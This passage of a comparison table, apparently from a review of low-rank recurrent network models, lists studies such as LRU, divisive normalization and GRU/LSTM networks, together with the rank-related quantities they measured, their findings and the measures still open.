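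| LRU, a state-space model (Zucchet and colleagues) | Error in imitating attention | Lower with an added input gate | All four quantities |
| Excitatory-inhibitory networks and other nonlinearities (Krause and colleagues) | Part of W in use | A low-dimensional part is enough | Functional rank of ΔW |
| Divisive normalization, 256 units (Gu and colleagues) | W, singular values | Effective rank 35 to 38 on the velocity task | ΔW; performance after truncation |
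| GRU and LSTM, 256 units (Gu and colleagues) | W, singular values | Effective rank 240 to 244 on the velocity task | ΔW; performance after truncation |
| GRU or LSTM fitted with LINT | None | Left to future work by Valente and colleagues | Rank of the fit; effect of silencing units |
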